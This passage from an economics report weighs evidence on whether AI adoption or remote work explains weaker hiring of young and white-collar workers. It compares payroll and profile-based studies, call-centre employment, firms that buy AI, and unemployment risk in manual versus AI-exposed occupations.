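The two teams reach opposite conclusions. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and identified juniors mainly by job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and identified them by age. A 40-year-old who changes careers and takes a junior job would count as junior only in Lambert and Schindler's study. Neither definition is clearly better for judging whether AI harms newcomers.

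Lambert and Schindler also compared firms that had advertised remote work in 2021 and 2022 with firms that hadn't, matching them on their occupations' exposure to remote work and to AI. The firms that had advertised it went on to give juniors a smaller share of jobs, by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The researchers had no equally broad record of which firms had adopted AI, so they couldn't run the same test for AI.

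They estimate that by 2025, the share of new financial analyst hires who were senior rather than junior had risen by about five percentage points relative to carpenters. Other economists have also found a role for remote work. Temple University (2026) describes a study by Joshua Mask that found lower earnings for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI. Axios quotes New York Fed economists who think remote work has "meaningfully contributed" to young graduates' difficulties.

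Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that people can't do from home. Remote work can't easily explain this slower growth. These jobs include many clerical ones, so the result matters for comparing clerks with specialists.

The two causes may also work together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate, written tasks that software could take over. Steele and Cruz cite a study by Gregor Schubert that fits this idea. It found that firms that moved further towards remote work later mentioned AI more often in their job advertisements. If Deming is right, adjusting for remote work hides some of AI's effect, because the two together caused part of the decline.

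### White-collar jobs, call centres and firms that buy AI

The losses may extend beyond young workers. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that US white-collar employment was 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. As in the payroll study, the gap came from employers hiring fewer people. The researchers named AI only as a possible cause.

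The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that growth would have continued at its earlier pace, so the fall of 700,000 is more reliable. "White-collar" covers both clerks and highly paid specialists, and the total doesn't show how the losses are divided between them.

Call centres are a clearer case of lower-paid office work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association reported that the industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

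Firms that buy AI don't necessarily employ fewer people. Steele and Cruz describe a study of nearly 22,000 firms by Revelio Labs and Ramp, a financial services company. It followed firms after they began spending at least $100 a month on AI. In the third that spent most per employee, staff numbers grew by 10.2% over two years. Entry-level jobs led the growth, including those in sales and customer service. Staff numbers in the other two thirds didn't change significantly.

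This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly replaced juniors, but it is weak evidence that AI creates jobs. The heaviest spenders paid an average of only $33 per employee a month, which seems too little to cause such growth. Steele and Cruz raise the same doubt. Firms that were about to expand may have been more willing to buy new tools. The study compared them with firms that adopted AI later, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

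Firms that adopt AI could also grow by taking customers from competitors. Employment at those firms would then rise even if AI reduced the total number of jobs.

### Manual and hazardous work over the same years

Official unemployment claims allow a direct comparison between specialists and manual workers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* scores construction and extraction as the least exposed broad group, at 0.069, and computing as the most exposed, at 0.741. The paper estimates that the risk of claiming unemployment benefits is typically 20% to 80% lower in a fully exposed group than in one with no exposure. No real group is at either extreme, but the same estimates imply that the risk would be about 14% to 66% lower in computing than in construction and extraction.

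Since early 2022, this advantage has shrunk sharply, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. Exposed workers have mostly moved from a much lower risk of unemployment than builders and other manual workers towards a similar one. Nationally, their risk remains comparable to its level before the pandemic. Part of the builders' higher risk is seasonal, because construction claims rise every winter.

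Official employment counts show no general gain for manual jobs. The figures from Broady and colleagues start before the pandemic. Over the period they cover, roofers and hazardous materials workers gained jobs, while dishwashers and housekeeping cleaners lost about the same share of jobs as customer service representatives. Management analysts, a large specialist occupation, grew more than any of these.

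Young people without degrees, who are more likely to do manual and service work, have also had difficulties. The St. Louis Fed's *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* describes those out of school without a degree as among the hardest hit. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* seems to contradict this, reporting that unemployment is near historic lows for young workers without a bachelor's degree and among the highest on record for those with one.

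Both could be true, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. If young people without degrees stop looking, their unemployment rate can fall while fewer of them have jobs. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* found that growth in employment rates has lagged for young adults at every level of education, so AI in offices would explain at most part of the lag.

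Coresignal's *What 2.6 Million Job Ads Show About How Entry-Level Hiring Is Changing* (2026) compared American entry-level job advertisements from the first five months of 2025 and 2026. The share for exposed office roles grew while the share for manual and in-person roles shrank, so the advertisements don't show employers turning from junior office workers to manual ones. The number of office vacancies could still have fallen if manual vacancies fell faster. Advertisements also don't always lead to hires, which may be why payroll records show employment among young office workers shrinking over the same period.
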